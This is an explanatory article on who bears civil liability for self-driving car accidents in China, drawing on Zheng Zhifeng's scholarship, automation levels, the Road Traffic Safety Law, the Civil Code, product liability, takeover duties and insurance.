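# Zheng Zhifeng on who is liable for self-driving car accidents in China

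## Zheng Zhifeng's work and the accident rules it starts from

Traffic accident liability is the part of private law that determines who compensates the people a vehicle injures. With an ordinary car, the first person to consider is the driver. The starting point is less obvious with an autonomous vehicle, a car whose system can do all the driving under the conditions its makers designed it for. If such a car hits a cyclist while its system is driving, the cyclist might claim against the person in the driver's seat, the owner, the carmaker, the company that developed the driving system (the system provider) or, if the car is a robotaxi, the company that runs the service (the operator).

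China still has few of these cars. On December 15, 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved the first two models with conditional automation (L3) for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing, according to a November 2026 panel discussion in Legal Daily, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* ("As cars get smarter, who pays for the risk at the wheel?"). Driver assistance, which does part of the driving while a human stays responsible for it, is far more common. A ministry official said in July 2026 that 70.5% of the year's new cars had L2, the more advanced kind.

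### Zheng and the works

Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) is a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. Zheng's work on the subject goes back at least to a 2017 project on the challenges autonomous vehicles pose for private law, part of a Ministry of Justice programme for young researchers. By 2019 Zheng, then a lecturer, headed a research centre on autonomous driving law at the university. Zheng Zhifeng is a different person from Zheng Fei (郑飞) of China University of Political Science and Law, whom journalists often quoted in 2026 on the draft traffic law.

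Zheng's work closest to this topic is a 2018 article in the journal *法学* ("Law Science"), 《自动驾驶汽车的交通事故侵权责任》 ("Tort liability for traffic accidents involving autonomous vehicles"). It covers who owes the victim compensation and on what legal ground. A later article on criminal responsibility for such crashes, *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, cites Zheng's for the case of a user who learns that the weather is unsuitable for automated driving but switches the system on anyway. If the car then fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, or skids, the user is liable. The user's mistake was activating the system, so a user can be at fault for a crash even if they weren't driving.

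Zheng also translated a book by the American lawyer John Frank Weaver. An extract appeared in Chinese as a journal article, *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots") (Weaver, 2019). In it, Weaver asks what should happen when a machine causes harm but no human was careless and the machine had no defect. He proposes giving the AI legal personality and paying victims out of insurance or a reserve fund. The translation is no evidence that Zheng agrees with this proposal.

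By 2024 Zheng was writing about AI in general, while Chinese legal scholars were pressing for a national AI law. Zheng and six others drafted a model law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which circulated among scholars that March. It has no official force. It places duties on AI developers, providers and users, and makes each legally responsible for its own activities. Zheng also contributed, with seven others, to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a printed discussion of whether China needs such a law and could write one.

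Two journal articles from the same year address liability directly. In *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the liable parties and designing the liability rules for AI in use"), Zheng (2024) asks which of the three groups should answer first to a victim, and whether they should pay only when they are at fault. Zheng would not put developers first. Zheng proposes liability without fault for high-risk AI, a rebuttable presumption of fault for limited-risk AI, and ordinary fault liability for low-risk AI.

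The other article, Zheng's *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the legislation on AI product liability"), is about the makers of AI products. Zheng asks what counts as a product when it is partly software, when it is defective, how courts should decide what caused the harm, and which defences producers should keep once products learn and update after sale. On causation, Zheng wants courts to distinguish AI that assists a human from AI that replaces one, since the human's own conduct is much more likely to have contributed to the harm in the first case. The article covers AI products generally, but China already classifies cars in roughly this way.

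### Levels of automation

The classification is the national standard GB/T 40429-2021, which has six levels. Shen (2024) notes in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, a Japanese-language study of Chinese accident liability, that the standard's drafters worked from the American standard SAE J3016. The levels will therefore look familiar to readers outside China.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
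|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Emergency assistance | Warns, or steps in briefly, for example with emergency braking | Drives |
| L1 | Partial driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| L2 | Combined driver assistance | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and corrects |
| L3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving within its design conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
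| L4 | High automation | Does all the driving within its design conditions, and brings the car to safety if nobody takes over | Need not supervise within those conditions |
| L5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Need not supervise |

On a clear motorway, an L2 car and an L3 car may behave identically for an hour. The legal difference is who is performing the driving task. The standard does not settle this for legal purposes, because it is a recommended technical standard and was not written to allocate compensation.

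Under Guiding Case 271, a criminal case that the Supreme People's Court published for lower courts to follow, whoever activates an L2 system is still the person driving, even from the passenger seat. Shortly after one in the morning on September 13, 2025, a driver surnamed Wang set off drunk, activated the car's L2 system, used an illegal add-on to defeat its driver monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. Twenty-two minutes later the car had stopped near its destination and was blocking the road, and passers-by called the police. The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving and imposed a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. It reasoned that an L2 system can only help a driver, not replace one, because it cannot drive safely in every road environment.

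Tian Zhipeng, a former prosecutor and one of the panellists in Legal Daily, treats this as the starting point for every kind of responsibility at L2, including civil claims. If an L2 car runs a red light on its own, the driver still gets the fine and the penalty points, and current law provides no way to pass them to the carmaker.

The court's reasoning does not apply to L3, because it depends on the system being unable to drive alone. From L3 upwards, the system can do so within its design conditions. The step from L2 to L3 in the table therefore matters much more in law than the step from L1 to L2.

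But a car's level is not enough to decide a case, because an owner who is steering an L3 car by hand is an ordinary driver. A comparative study of Chinese local regulations, *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究*, therefore divides accidents by whether the automated function was activated, meaning switched on and driving at the relevant moment. If the function was activated, there is "liability of the car", which in principle falls under product liability. Otherwise, there is "liability of the person" under the traditional accident rules.

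### Who pays after an ordinary accident

Those two bodies of law existed long before autonomous vehicles. Motor vehicle accident liability covers what drivers, owners and other users owe victims, and product liability covers what producers and sellers owe for defective goods.

The central accident rule is Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Compulsory traffic insurance, the liability cover that every motor vehicle in China must carry, pays first, up to fixed limits. The rule for the rest of the loss depends on whom the vehicle hit.

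In an accident between motor vehicles, the party at fault pays, and if both were at fault they share the loss in proportion to their fault. In practice, the traffic police first assess the accident and assign each party full, primary, equal or secondary responsibility, based on what each did and how serious the fault was.

The law is stricter when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or someone on a bicycle or other non-motorised vehicle. If that person was not at fault, the vehicle side pays. If there is evidence that the person was at fault, the vehicle side pays less, according to the degree of fault. If the vehicle side was not at fault, it still pays up to 10%. It owes nothing only if the person caused the collision deliberately.

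Suppose a victim has 400,000 yuan of losses left after the compulsory insurer has paid. If the victim was another motorist who was 30% at fault, the driver who was 70% at fault owes 280,000 yuan. If the victim was a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, the driver owes the full 400,000. If the pedestrian ran out in front of a driver who was not at fault, the driver owes at most 40,000.

Article 76 refers throughout to the motor vehicle "side", without saying which person that is. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, fills this in. Article 1208 sends accident claims to the traffic law and the Code together, and the next four articles deal with cases in which several people have a connection to the car:

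- Under Article 1209, when someone rents or borrows a car, the user pays. The owner or manager pays a share only if also at fault, for instance for lending the car to someone known to be drunk or unlicensed.
- Under Article 1210, when an owner has sold and handed over a car but nobody has yet updated the registration, the buyer pays.
- Article 1211 covers commercial vehicles that an individual runs under a transport company's name and licence. The individual and the company are jointly liable.
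- Under Article 1212, a person who drives someone else's car without permission pays, and again the owner or manager shares the liability only if at fault.

In most of these cases, whoever controlled the car on the road is liable, and an owner who merely owns it is not. Under Article 1213, the compulsory insurer pays first, any commercial insurer pays next within the terms of its policy, and the liable person pays the rest.

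Product liability works differently, because under Article 1202 of the Civil Code a producer must compensate people harmed by a defect in its product even if it was not careless. A defect is an unreasonable danger in the product, which includes a failure to meet a mandatory safety standard. Article 1203 lets the victim claim against either the producer or the seller, so someone injured by faulty brakes does not first have to work out whether the factory or the dealer is to blame. Whichever one pays may then have a right of recourse, which means recovering the money from the party ultimately responsible. A seller can recover from the producer if the producer caused the defect, and a producer can recover from the seller if the defect was the seller's fault.

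A victim who claims against a driver has to show that the driver did something wrong, at least if the victim is another motorist. A claim against a producer does not require proof of wrongdoing, but the victim has to show that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the accident, which is much harder when the suspected defect is in software.

### A driver to judge

The accident rules work well when there is a driver whose conduct can be examined. Law.asia's *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes the Road Traffic Safety Law as based mainly on human driving, with significant gaps where a system drives. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, Zheng Fei likewise objects that the existing law was written on the assumption that a human is always in control.

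The first difficulty is the word "fault". If two cars collide while one is driving itself at L4, the police can establish that the L4 car braked too late, and a court could ask whether a careful human would have braked sooner. That might show that the car was at fault, but it would not explain why the person in the seat, who had no duty to watch the road, should pay.

Pedestrians seem better protected, because a pedestrian who was not at fault can claim from the vehicle side. But if nobody in the car was at fault either, two parts of Article 76 conflict. One entitles the pedestrian to full compensation, while the other caps what the vehicle side must pay at 10%. This conflict seldom matters with human drivers, because a driver who hits a careful pedestrian has usually done something wrong, but it could arise regularly when an automated system is driving.

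Article 1209 has a similar difficulty. The "user" of a borrowed car is normally its driver. In an L4 car, the user might be a passenger who entered a destination or the operator of a robotaxi fleet, or there might be no clear user.

Product liability fills part of the gap, but only where there is a defect. Weaver gives an example without one. Two autonomous vehicles are travelling on a motorway, the one in the left lane slightly ahead. A deer runs into the left lane. The first car swerves right to avoid it, the second swerves right to avoid the first and hits a tree, and a passenger in the second car breaks an arm. Any other manoeuvre by the second car would have injured more people. Both systems worked as intended, and no occupant had reason to intervene. Weaver was writing about American law, but the Chinese rules would also leave the passenger with no one to claim from beyond whatever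 insurance covers, because Article 76 requires a party at fault and Article 1202 requires a defect. Accidents like this are probably rare. Cases where a defect exists but nobody can prove it are likely to be more common, and they leave the victim in the same position.

A legislature could avoid the problem by making the person who switches the system on liable for whatever follows, as some American states did in their early laws. Weaver objects that this is like holding a lift passenger liable for an accident because they pressed the button. The comparison suits a robotaxi better than an L3 car, whose user must still take over when prompted.

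## Liability of the driver and the owner at each level of automation

Liability in Zheng's fog example depends on the user's fault. Zheng returned to the subject in 2021 with 《自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任的立法论与解释论》, an article in the journal *东方法学* ("Oriental Law") on how to write new accident rules for autonomous vehicles and how to interpret the existing ones. Shen lists it among the works that read Article 76 as a rule of presumed fault when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. On that reading, the burden is on the driver to prove that they were not careless.

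Most Chinese scholars call the same rule liability without fault, according to Shen, because even a blameless driver owes up to 10%. That cap applies on either reading, so the practical question is who must prove what. The burden of proof matters more when the car was driving itself, because the evidence is then in the car's records. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) pointed out in an editorial, *自动驾驶立法破冰，权责归位是关键* ("Self-driving legislation breaks the ice"), that working out which mode a car was in depends almost entirely on data from the carmaker.

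What drivers must prove depends on what they still had to do, and this changes with the level of automation.

### Driver assistance (L0 to L2)

Up to L2, the human has all the duties of an ordinary driver. The main authority is Guiding Case 271, which the Supreme People's Court published in February 2026. It is a criminal case about an offence that requires no victim, so it does not decide who compensates whom. But its finding that Wang, asleep in the passenger seat, was still driving is easy to apply to civil claims, because a leading commentary that Shen cites takes the "user" in Article 1209 to mean the driver.

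A new mandatory standard for L2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes the same approach. It applies from January 1, 2027, and its definition of combined driver assistance assumes that the driver continuously watches the traffic and controls the car, according to National Business Daily (2026) in *"临危甩锅"成历史* ("Last-second blame-shifting is history"). If an L2 car drifts into a cyclist while its driver is reading a message, the driver is at fault for looking away, regardless of what the system did.

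The driver's share of the loss then usually follows the police assessment. Full responsibility means 100%, primary 70%, equal 50% and secondary 30%. Judges can depart from the assessment. In a Guangxi case that Shen describes, the police blamed a motorcyclist and a pedestrian equally. The motorcycle did not meet technical standards and its rider had not slowed down, while the pedestrian had crossed in the wrong place without looking. The court raised the rider's responsibility to primary, reasoning that a person driving a motor vehicle has an advantage over a pedestrian and must take more care. That reasoning would not favour a driver who had left the steering to an L2 system.

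One objection is that people are bad at what L2 requires of them. *两种技术图式不兼容* ("Two incompatible technical schemas", 2025) traces the risks of L2 to a contradiction in its design. Designers treat the driver as an unreliable supervisor in normal driving but depend on the same person as a reliable backup in an emergency. Meanwhile, the driver's skills fade from lack of use. This is a good argument for better-designed cars and perhaps for claims against their makers, but a weaker one for excusing the driver, because a cyclist hit by the car had no say in whether anyone was watching the road.

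### L3 while the system is driving

At L3, reading a message is no longer a fault in itself. Drivers may do other things as long as they take over when the system cannot handle the situation, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *基于认知机制的有条件自动驾驶接管中的人因问题*, a review of the psychology of takeover.

The user still has some duties, including the one in Zheng's fog example. Wei Chao cites that example in an article on criminal responsibility and adds a duty to maintain the car. A user who ignores a repair warning is responsible if worn brakes or a dirty camera then cause a crash. The user must also stay able to take over, which presumably rules out moving to the back seat.

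Beyond those duties, it is hard to see what an L3 driver could be blamed for while the system is driving. In *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析* (2022), on unavoidable collisions, the criminal law scholar Cai Mengjian likewise assigns the duty to act to the driver at L0 to L2, but to the system at L3 while it is operating. Zheng's later distinction between AI that assists a human and AI that replaces one supports the same conclusion, because an L3 system replaces the driver until it issues a takeover request.

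Shenzhen's local regulations do not follow this logic. If an L3 car is at fault, its driver compensates the victim, even if the system made the mistake. The drafters said that existing law can handle any car with a driver in it. Shen finds this explanation inadequate because it does not justify making the driver pay.

Zheng Fei told Yicai (2026) for *自动驾驶将正式入法* ("Self-driving is about to enter the law") that control has passed to the system by L3, so it would be neither fair nor reasonable to keep holding the driver responsible. The comment concerned traffic violations, for which the 2026 draft law would hold carmakers responsible. Caijing (2026) notes in *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？* ("Who pays when self-driving goes wrong?") that this provision does not also shift all civil compensation to carmakers.

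Each approach has a drawback. Suppose an L3 system brakes too late and hits the car in front, without first alerting the driver to take over. If liability depends on the driver's fault, the driver owes nothing and the other motorist must claim against the manufacturer, which is slower and harder. Under the Shenzhen rule, the motorist gets compensation, but from someone who did nothing wrong. Zheng's presumption of fault does not help this motorist, because it covers only pedestrians and people on non-motorised vehicles.

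### Takeover

The driver must normally take over when the system issues a request, and Cai holds that the duty to act returns to the driver at that moment. Taken literally, this makes drivers responsible before they have had time to look up. The Shenzhen regulations are almost as strict, requiring an L3 driver to respond "immediately", according to Law.asia. Under the Japanese government's less strict definition of L3, which Shen uses to explain the level, the driver is expected to respond appropriately.

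No human can respond instantly to a request to take over. Ma and colleagues explain that drivers must first switch their attention from whatever they were doing and then work out what is going on around the car. How well they do this depends on the form of the request, the activity it interrupts, the traffic and the individual driver. Someone watching an empty road needs less time than someone absorbed in a film in heavy rain. A legal minimum number of seconds would be easy to apply, but would be too short for some drivers and longer than others need.

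Speed also matters, because a car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres every second. A takeover request one second before impact leaves less than half the distance the car needs to stop, even if the driver brakes at once, while a request ten seconds before impact leaves over 300 metres.

A driver who sleeps through ten seconds of alarms has clearly failed to respond, but a driver can't be faulted for failing to respond within one second. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a driver takes the wheel after four seconds and swerves the wrong way. Southern Metropolis Daily wrote in its editorial that the draft traffic law leaves open who is liable if the system gives a prompt and the driver does not react in time.

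Criminal lawyers have examined this in more depth than civil lawyers. In *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任* (2025), Yang Ning considers safety operators, who sit in autonomous vehicles to step in when needed. Yang treats a failure to take over as unlawful in itself, but sets out the case for letting operators plead in exceptional cases that they reasonably relied on the system. Whether the reliance was reasonable would depend on the level of automation, the operator, the system and how the two interacted. In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法应对* (2018), Huang Bo likewise wants the law to allow drivers some trust in the machine.

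Huang begins with the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had detected her, but its software determined that no reaction was needed, and the person at the wheel was not looking at the road. The owner of an L3 car might have a good defence here, since the system issued no request to take over. A safety operator would be in a weaker position, because their job is to watch the road. Either could still face a civil claim even with a defence to a criminal charge, because civil fault is generally easier to establish.

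If the takeover request comes too late for anyone to act on it, the driver is not at fault and the natural claim is against the maker. Liability is harder to assign when the system switches itself off just before impact, because it seems to depend on whether the system was activated. National Business Daily reports that such switch-offs are common in crashes involving L2 cars. At L2 they should make little difference to the driver's liability, since the driver should have been watching all along. They don't clear the carmaker either. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that a victim can sue both the driver and the maker if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm.

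At L3, switching the system off before a crash could change who is liable. If courts looked only at the moment of impact, a carmaker could avoid liability by programming its cars to hand back control whenever a crash became unavoidable. Courts therefore have to look at the earlier moment when the danger arose and the system was still driving.

Deciding whether a driver took over in time requires a reliable timeline. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that carmakers should bear more of the burden of proof because they have more of the data. They could use it to show that a driver took over too late or used the system outside its intended conditions. Zheng's presumption puts the burden on the driver instead, because it concerns the driver's liability to the victim. If an L3 car injures a pedestrian, the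 driver must show that the request to take over came too late, and may need the carmaker's records to do so. The pedestrian is protected either way, but a blameless driver without those records could still be held liable.

### L4 and L5, with no driver

From L4 upwards, the occupant has no duty to take over driving and may have no duties at all. But Zhang Li, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai (2026) for *读懂最高法新规* ("Understanding the Supreme Court's new rules") that occupants might still be liable for failing to supervise the car, as distinct from driving it, and that this question would have to wait for experience. An example might be a passenger who sees smoke coming from the battery and continues the trip, though such a duty would not cover many accidents.

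Shenzhen's rules therefore make the owner or manager pay, while Shanghai's make the company running the service pay first and then let it recover the money from the manufacturer or others responsible, as CleanTechnica (2025) reports in an article on a trip to China.

Chinese scholars already have a test that supports this. Shen explains that they decide who belongs to the "motor vehicle side" in Article 76 by asking who controls the operation of the car and who benefits from it. Owners of driverless cars still do both, because they decide whether the car goes out, where it goes and in what condition, and they get the journey or the fare. They can also insure against the risk more easily than most people, since every car must carry compulsory traffic insurance.

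This would still be a considerable change for private owners, who now pay for an accident when someone else is driving only if they were at fault themselves. In another Guangxi case in Shen's study, a man went to work in Guangdong and left his car and its keys at home. His brother took the car and killed someone riding an electric vehicle. The court ordered the owner to pay 30% of what remained after insurance, because he had been careless with the keys. An L4 car needs no trusted driver, so this kind of carelessness largely disappears. Maintenance matters more, but a well-maintained car can still hit someone, and an owner who has to pay in that case is liable without fault.

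One objection to holding private owners liable is that they have no influence over how the car drives. They did not write the software and cannot inspect it, and an update may change it overnight. Huang Jingxuan's *无人驾驶汽车交通事故侵权责任主体认定研究* (2024) concludes that at high levels of automation the producer and seller should be liable for accidents, not the user. The control test does not refute this objection, because "control" can mean control of the trip, which the owner has, or control of the driving, which the maker has. The objection is weaker for a robotaxi operator, which chooses its routes, monitors its fleet and can take a bad software version off the road.

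Under Shenzhen's rules, the owner or manager pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the producer or seller if the car was defective. The victim therefore does not have to argue about whether the software was at fault.

This recourse works well for an operator with lawyers and engineers, but less well for a family with one car. The owner still has to prove the defect and bear the loss in the meantime. If there was no defect, as in Weaver's deer example, the owner has nobody to recover from. Recourse is a good reason for making the owner pay first, but the arguments from benefit and insurance are needed to explain why the owner should bear the loss in the end.

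Public opinion may support user liability more than the legal arguments do. In *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, using accidents in which a car injured a pedestrian. Participants held people riding in driverless cars more responsible than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although none of them could control the vehicle. This applied to both owners and robotaxi passengers, in China and South Korea. Because participants also blamed robotaxi passengers, who neither own nor maintain the car, the finding is a poor guide to who should pay.

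Zheng's 2024 proposals are closer to the idea of paying victims first and recovering the money later than to Huang Jingxuan's view. Zheng would not have victims claim against the developer first, so they would claim against the providers and users of AI. If a driverless car counts as high-risk AI, liability would also not depend on fault.

### The system as driver or legal person

When no human is driving, another option is to treat the driving system as the driver. Huang Bo proposes doing this in criminal law, mainly to adjust the human's legal duties. This would not by itself provide compensation, because a driving system has no assets.

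Other scholars would therefore give the car legal personality and assets of its own. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), an article on tort liability for self-driving cars, proposes that insurance pay first for private cars. The police would then assess the car's responsibility as its "driver", and the car would pay the rest from its own assets, with recourse against the designer, maker, seller or user. For public transport, the industry would pay through a common fund. Xu Zhongyuan (2019) argues for a more limited "instrumental personality" in *论智能汽车侵权责任立法*, on legislation for smart cars.

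Feng Jue, in a paper for a joint Chinese and Japanese symposium on who pays for self-driving accidents, opposes Xu's idea. Feng thinks that those who want to create a new legal person must show that it is necessary and would work, and that an analogy with companies is not enough. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no legal or moral barrier to giving AI legal personality and suggests that compulsory insurance could serve the same purpose as a company's registered capital, but considers the change unnecessary as long as existing law is adequate.

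Zheng translated Weaver's argument for legal personality, but Zheng's own 2024 proposals divide liability among developers, providers and users, all of them people or companies. Feng's demand that legal personality bring a practical benefit is hard to meet for cars. In the scheme Feng criticises, makers, developers and drivers would pay into a fund for the car, so the money would still come from parties a victim might otherwise sue directly.

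## Liability of the manufacturer and the system provider, and the role of insurance

Of the parties a victim might sue directly, the carmaker has the most influence over how an autonomous vehicle drives and usually has the most money. The claim against it is for product liability. Zheng's 2024 article on AI products works within product liability law and proposes changes to how courts establish causation and to the defences open to producers. The comparative study of local regulations applies the same law to cars with the self-driving system activated, and also concludes that the law needs additional rules.

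### Software, carmakers and system providers

China's Product Quality Law applies to goods processed or manufactured for sale. A car is clearly a product, so a victim can claim that the car is defective whether the fault is in a brake or in the code. Software is harder to classify when a company supplies it separately, for example when a system provider licenses it to a carmaker. In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, an article on how tort law should respond to AI, Ning and Li (2020) classify AI as a product because it lacks the attributes of a legal person. Zheng sees no need for a special defence for open-source software. Such a defence would matter only if supplying software could make someone liable as a producer, so Zheng presumably accepts that it can.

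The carmaker is easier for the victim to sue, because the victim doesn't need to know who wrote the software. The carmaker can then try to recover the money from the system provider. Article 1204 of the Civil Code lets producers recover compensation from third parties, such as carriers and warehouse keepers, whose fault made the product defective. If the article also covers system providers, the carmaker would still have to prove fault, so its supply contract with the provider may matter more.

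Ning and Li would also let victims sue the designer without proving fault, because designing AI is complex work that is separate from manufacturing. A system provider would count as a designer. Zheng would not have victims claim against the developer first. When a carmaker buys its driving system from a software company, the carmaker looks most like Zheng's "provider" and the software company like the "developer", so the victim would start with the carmaker. Official drafts have also moved toward the carmaker. A 2021 proposal by the Ministry of Public Security named the driver and the system's developer as the responsible parties, while the 2026 draft law names carmakers and importers for traffic violations, as Caijing reports.

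Robotaxis add an operator to the parties who may be liable. After the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the ride-hailing company, the technology supplier and the carmaker all faced claims, according to *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026), a study of ten countries. A product defect is often hard to separate from poor operation. If a robotaxi hits someone because mud covered a camera, the operator should have cleaned the camera, but the system should arguably have detected the mud and stopped the car.

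### What counts as a defect

Tian Yongwei, a lawyer on the Legal Daily panel, gives the examples of a car that fails to brake or to recognise an obstacle when it should as defects. Shen finds that Chinese courts mainly ask whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, and that meeting an official standard does not prove it was safe.

In a Henan case that Shen describes, a firework flew sideways and destroyed a spectator's eye. The manufacturer submitted inspection reports showing that its fireworks met the safety standards, but the court held that a product can meet the standards and still be defective. In a Beijing case, a man died after his neck became trapped in a storage bed. No standard covered the part that trapped him, and the court said this did not settle whether the bed was defective. The 2026 draft traffic law would require autonomous vehicles to pass a test of whether they follow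 traffic rules before they are sold. Under the reasoning in these cases, passing the test would not protect a carmaker from a claim.

Courts therefore need something else to compare the car with. According to Shen, they usually ask what safety a consumer could expect, although some scholars would weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Buyers of an L3 car can reasonably expect it to drive at least as well as a careful person. Judges are familiar with this comparison, but it would excuse a system that made no use of its faster reactions. It would also treat as defective a system that crashes far less often than people do but occasionally misses a pedestrian whom anyone would have seen, although a good average seems a weak reason to tell that pedestrian's family that the car was not defective.

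Comparing the car with another automated system avoids the first problem, because a court can ask whether a better design was available at a reasonable cost. But if courts always used the best system on the market for comparison, every other manufacturer's cars would count as defective. A fairer comparison would be with what a competent manufacturer could have achieved when that version of the software was released.

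Poor instructions can also make a product defective. In a Zhejiang case in Shen's study, a company sold a machine as an electric bicycle, though it was so fast and heavy that it legally counted as a motor vehicle. Its rider hit a pedestrian. The police held the rider fully responsible, but the court found the design and warnings defective and ordered the manufacturer to pay 20% and the rider 80%. Carmakers that exaggerate what driver assistance can do might face similar claims. Beijing Business Today (2026) reports in *自动驾驶人机权责首次划定* ("Human and machine responsibility defined for the first time") that some cars are marketed as "L2.99999".

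### Proving the defect and the cause

Most Chinese product liability claims over assisted driving have failed, according to *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance*, which cites litigation over Tesla accidents in 2016 and 2021. Drivers often could not obtain the evidence they needed or show that the system's performance had caused the crash.

Zheng combines a presumption of causation with the distinction between AI that assists a human and AI that replaces one. Courts would also ask whether the user's conduct and the system's conduct were alternative causes of the harm. Suppose an L3 car brakes late and its driver also takes over late. The carmaker can blame the driver, the driver can blame the system, and the victim may be unable to prove either claim. The presumption would require the carmaker to show that its system did not cause the crash.

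Even with a presumption of causation, a victim would still have to prove a defect. Ning and Li would reverse that burden too, so that producers would have to show that their design was not defective. With both changes, a victim would need to prove little more than that a car with its system activated had hit them. That would help victims considerably, but it might also make carmakers liable for crashes in which their systems had worked properly, because proving that complex software has no flaw is very hard.

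A less drastic remedy is to give claimants the carmaker's driving data. In October 2026 the Beijing Financial Court, the city's financial regulator and the Insurance Association of China published a report on the insurance disputes they expect over connected cars. CCTV News (2026) describes one of the report's model cases in *智能汽车事故理赔举证责任如何分配* ("Who must prove what in smart-car insurance claims").

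The owner of an L2 car has a policy whose limit rises from 2 million to 4 million yuan if driver assistance is on during an accident. A friend borrows the car and has an accident. The insurer cannot tell from the cloud data whether driver assistance was on, and the owner refuses to hand over the dashcam video. The friend sues for the higher limit.

The judges would require the friend to prove the accident, the loss and the contract, and to offer some initial evidence that the function was on. The friend could then ask the court to order the carmaker to produce its data. If the carmaker refused without good reason, or if the data had gaps or signs of tampering, the court would make a finding against the carmaker. But if the main obstacle was the owner's refusal to hand over the video, the claim for the higher limit would fail.

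The same evidence rule could help someone suing over a defect. When one party withholds evidence, the court can accept the other party's claim about what it would show, for instance that the car detected a pedestrian and did not brake. Carmakers have often refused to hand over complete data even when courts ordered it, citing security or confidentiality. The Beijing judges' answer is to let a third party examine confidential algorithms under controlled conditions.

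Disclosure has limits, though. An autonomous vehicle may produce around 3,600 gigabytes of data an hour, so a carmaker is unlikely to keep all of it. Even a complete log may show that the system misclassified a pedestrian without showing why.

### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A producer can escape liability on three grounds under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law: it never put the product into circulation, the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The second and third grounds suit products that stay the same after sale.

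In another of the Beijing report's model cases, an L3 car receives new driving software over the air and hits a pedestrian a few days later. If the new software caused the crash, the carmaker could argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the car. Zheng says that courts applying this defence must take account of how AI products learn and receive upgrades. Courts could, for example, treat each update as a new product and ask whether the flaw was present when the company sent the update out.

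That works if the company trains its system centrally and distributes the result. If a car changed its own behaviour as it drove, there would be no release date to use, and a court might have to ask whether the original design allowed the car to learn something dangerous.

Zheng would also limit the third defence by distinguishing between AI systems according to risk and requiring producers to keep monitoring their products after sale. Suppose a system mistakes an unusual type of trailer for open road. After the first crash, the carmaker might honestly say that nobody could have foreseen it. After several similar incidents, it would either know of the problem from monitoring its fleet or have breached its duty to monitor.

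Existing law partly addresses this problem. Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires producers that discover a defect after sale to respond, for example with a warning or a recall, and makes them liable for any additional harm if they respond too late or inadequately. Zheng's duty to observe would make it harder for a producer to avoid this obligation by not looking for defects. But neither rule helps the victim of the first crash if the defence still applies to that crash.

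### The effect on innovation

Jiang and Gao (2024) argue in *AI产品侵权归责原则的法经济学考察*, an economic analysis of liability for AI products, that producers should pay only when they are at fault. A producer at fault would share the loss with the driver. If the producer had taken due care, the driver would bear the whole loss, even if they were blameless. The rule would reward careful development and protect companies from paying for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

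But the driver of an L3 car with the system switched on could not have prevented those accidents either. A buyer who knew about the rule might leave the system off or not pay for it at all, which would do little to encourage innovation.

In the article on AI providers and users, Zheng argues that liability without fault compensates victims fully and distributes the risks of the technology fairly. The lighter rules for other AI are meant to balance risk against responsibility. They would help developers of low-risk software but would do little for carmakers, because cars can kill people.

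Wang Wei, deputy head of legal affairs at the carmaker BAIC, told a forum that companies want motor insurance and product liability insurance to fit together without leaving gaps or shifting too much liability onto carmakers, as China Youth Daily (2026) reports in *法律规则如何跟上智能驾驶发展* ("How legal rules can keep up with smart driving"). Insurance cannot remove the cost of accidents, but it can let carmakers pay a regular premium instead of facing an unpredictable court judgment.

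### Who should buy insurance

On June 22, 2026, a driverless delivery vehicle in Qingdao ran into the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light and pushed it into the car in front. The Tesla's owner suffered a head injury, and the repair estimate was 240,000 yuan. The police held the operator fully responsible, but the vehicle had no compulsory traffic insurance. The operator said it could not buy any because the vehicle had no ordinary vehicle licence. The operator did have 3 million yuan of public liability cover and offered the owner 100,000 yuan to settle, which the owner refused.

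Legal Daily (2026) describes the case in *应对自动驾驶，保险制度如何跟上* ("How insurance can keep up with self-driving"). Article 99 of the draft traffic law would close this gap by extending compulsory traffic insurance to autonomous vehicles. The draft leaves the details to the State Council, and it encourages but does not require carmakers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial insurance.

Cui Dongshu of the China Automobile Dealers Association expects two kinds of policy, according to Beijing Business Today. Owners would insure the car for when automated driving is off, and carmakers would buy product liability insurance for when it is on. Each premium would reflect the risk its buyer controls. But if the insurers disagreed about whether the system was on, the victim could be left waiting.

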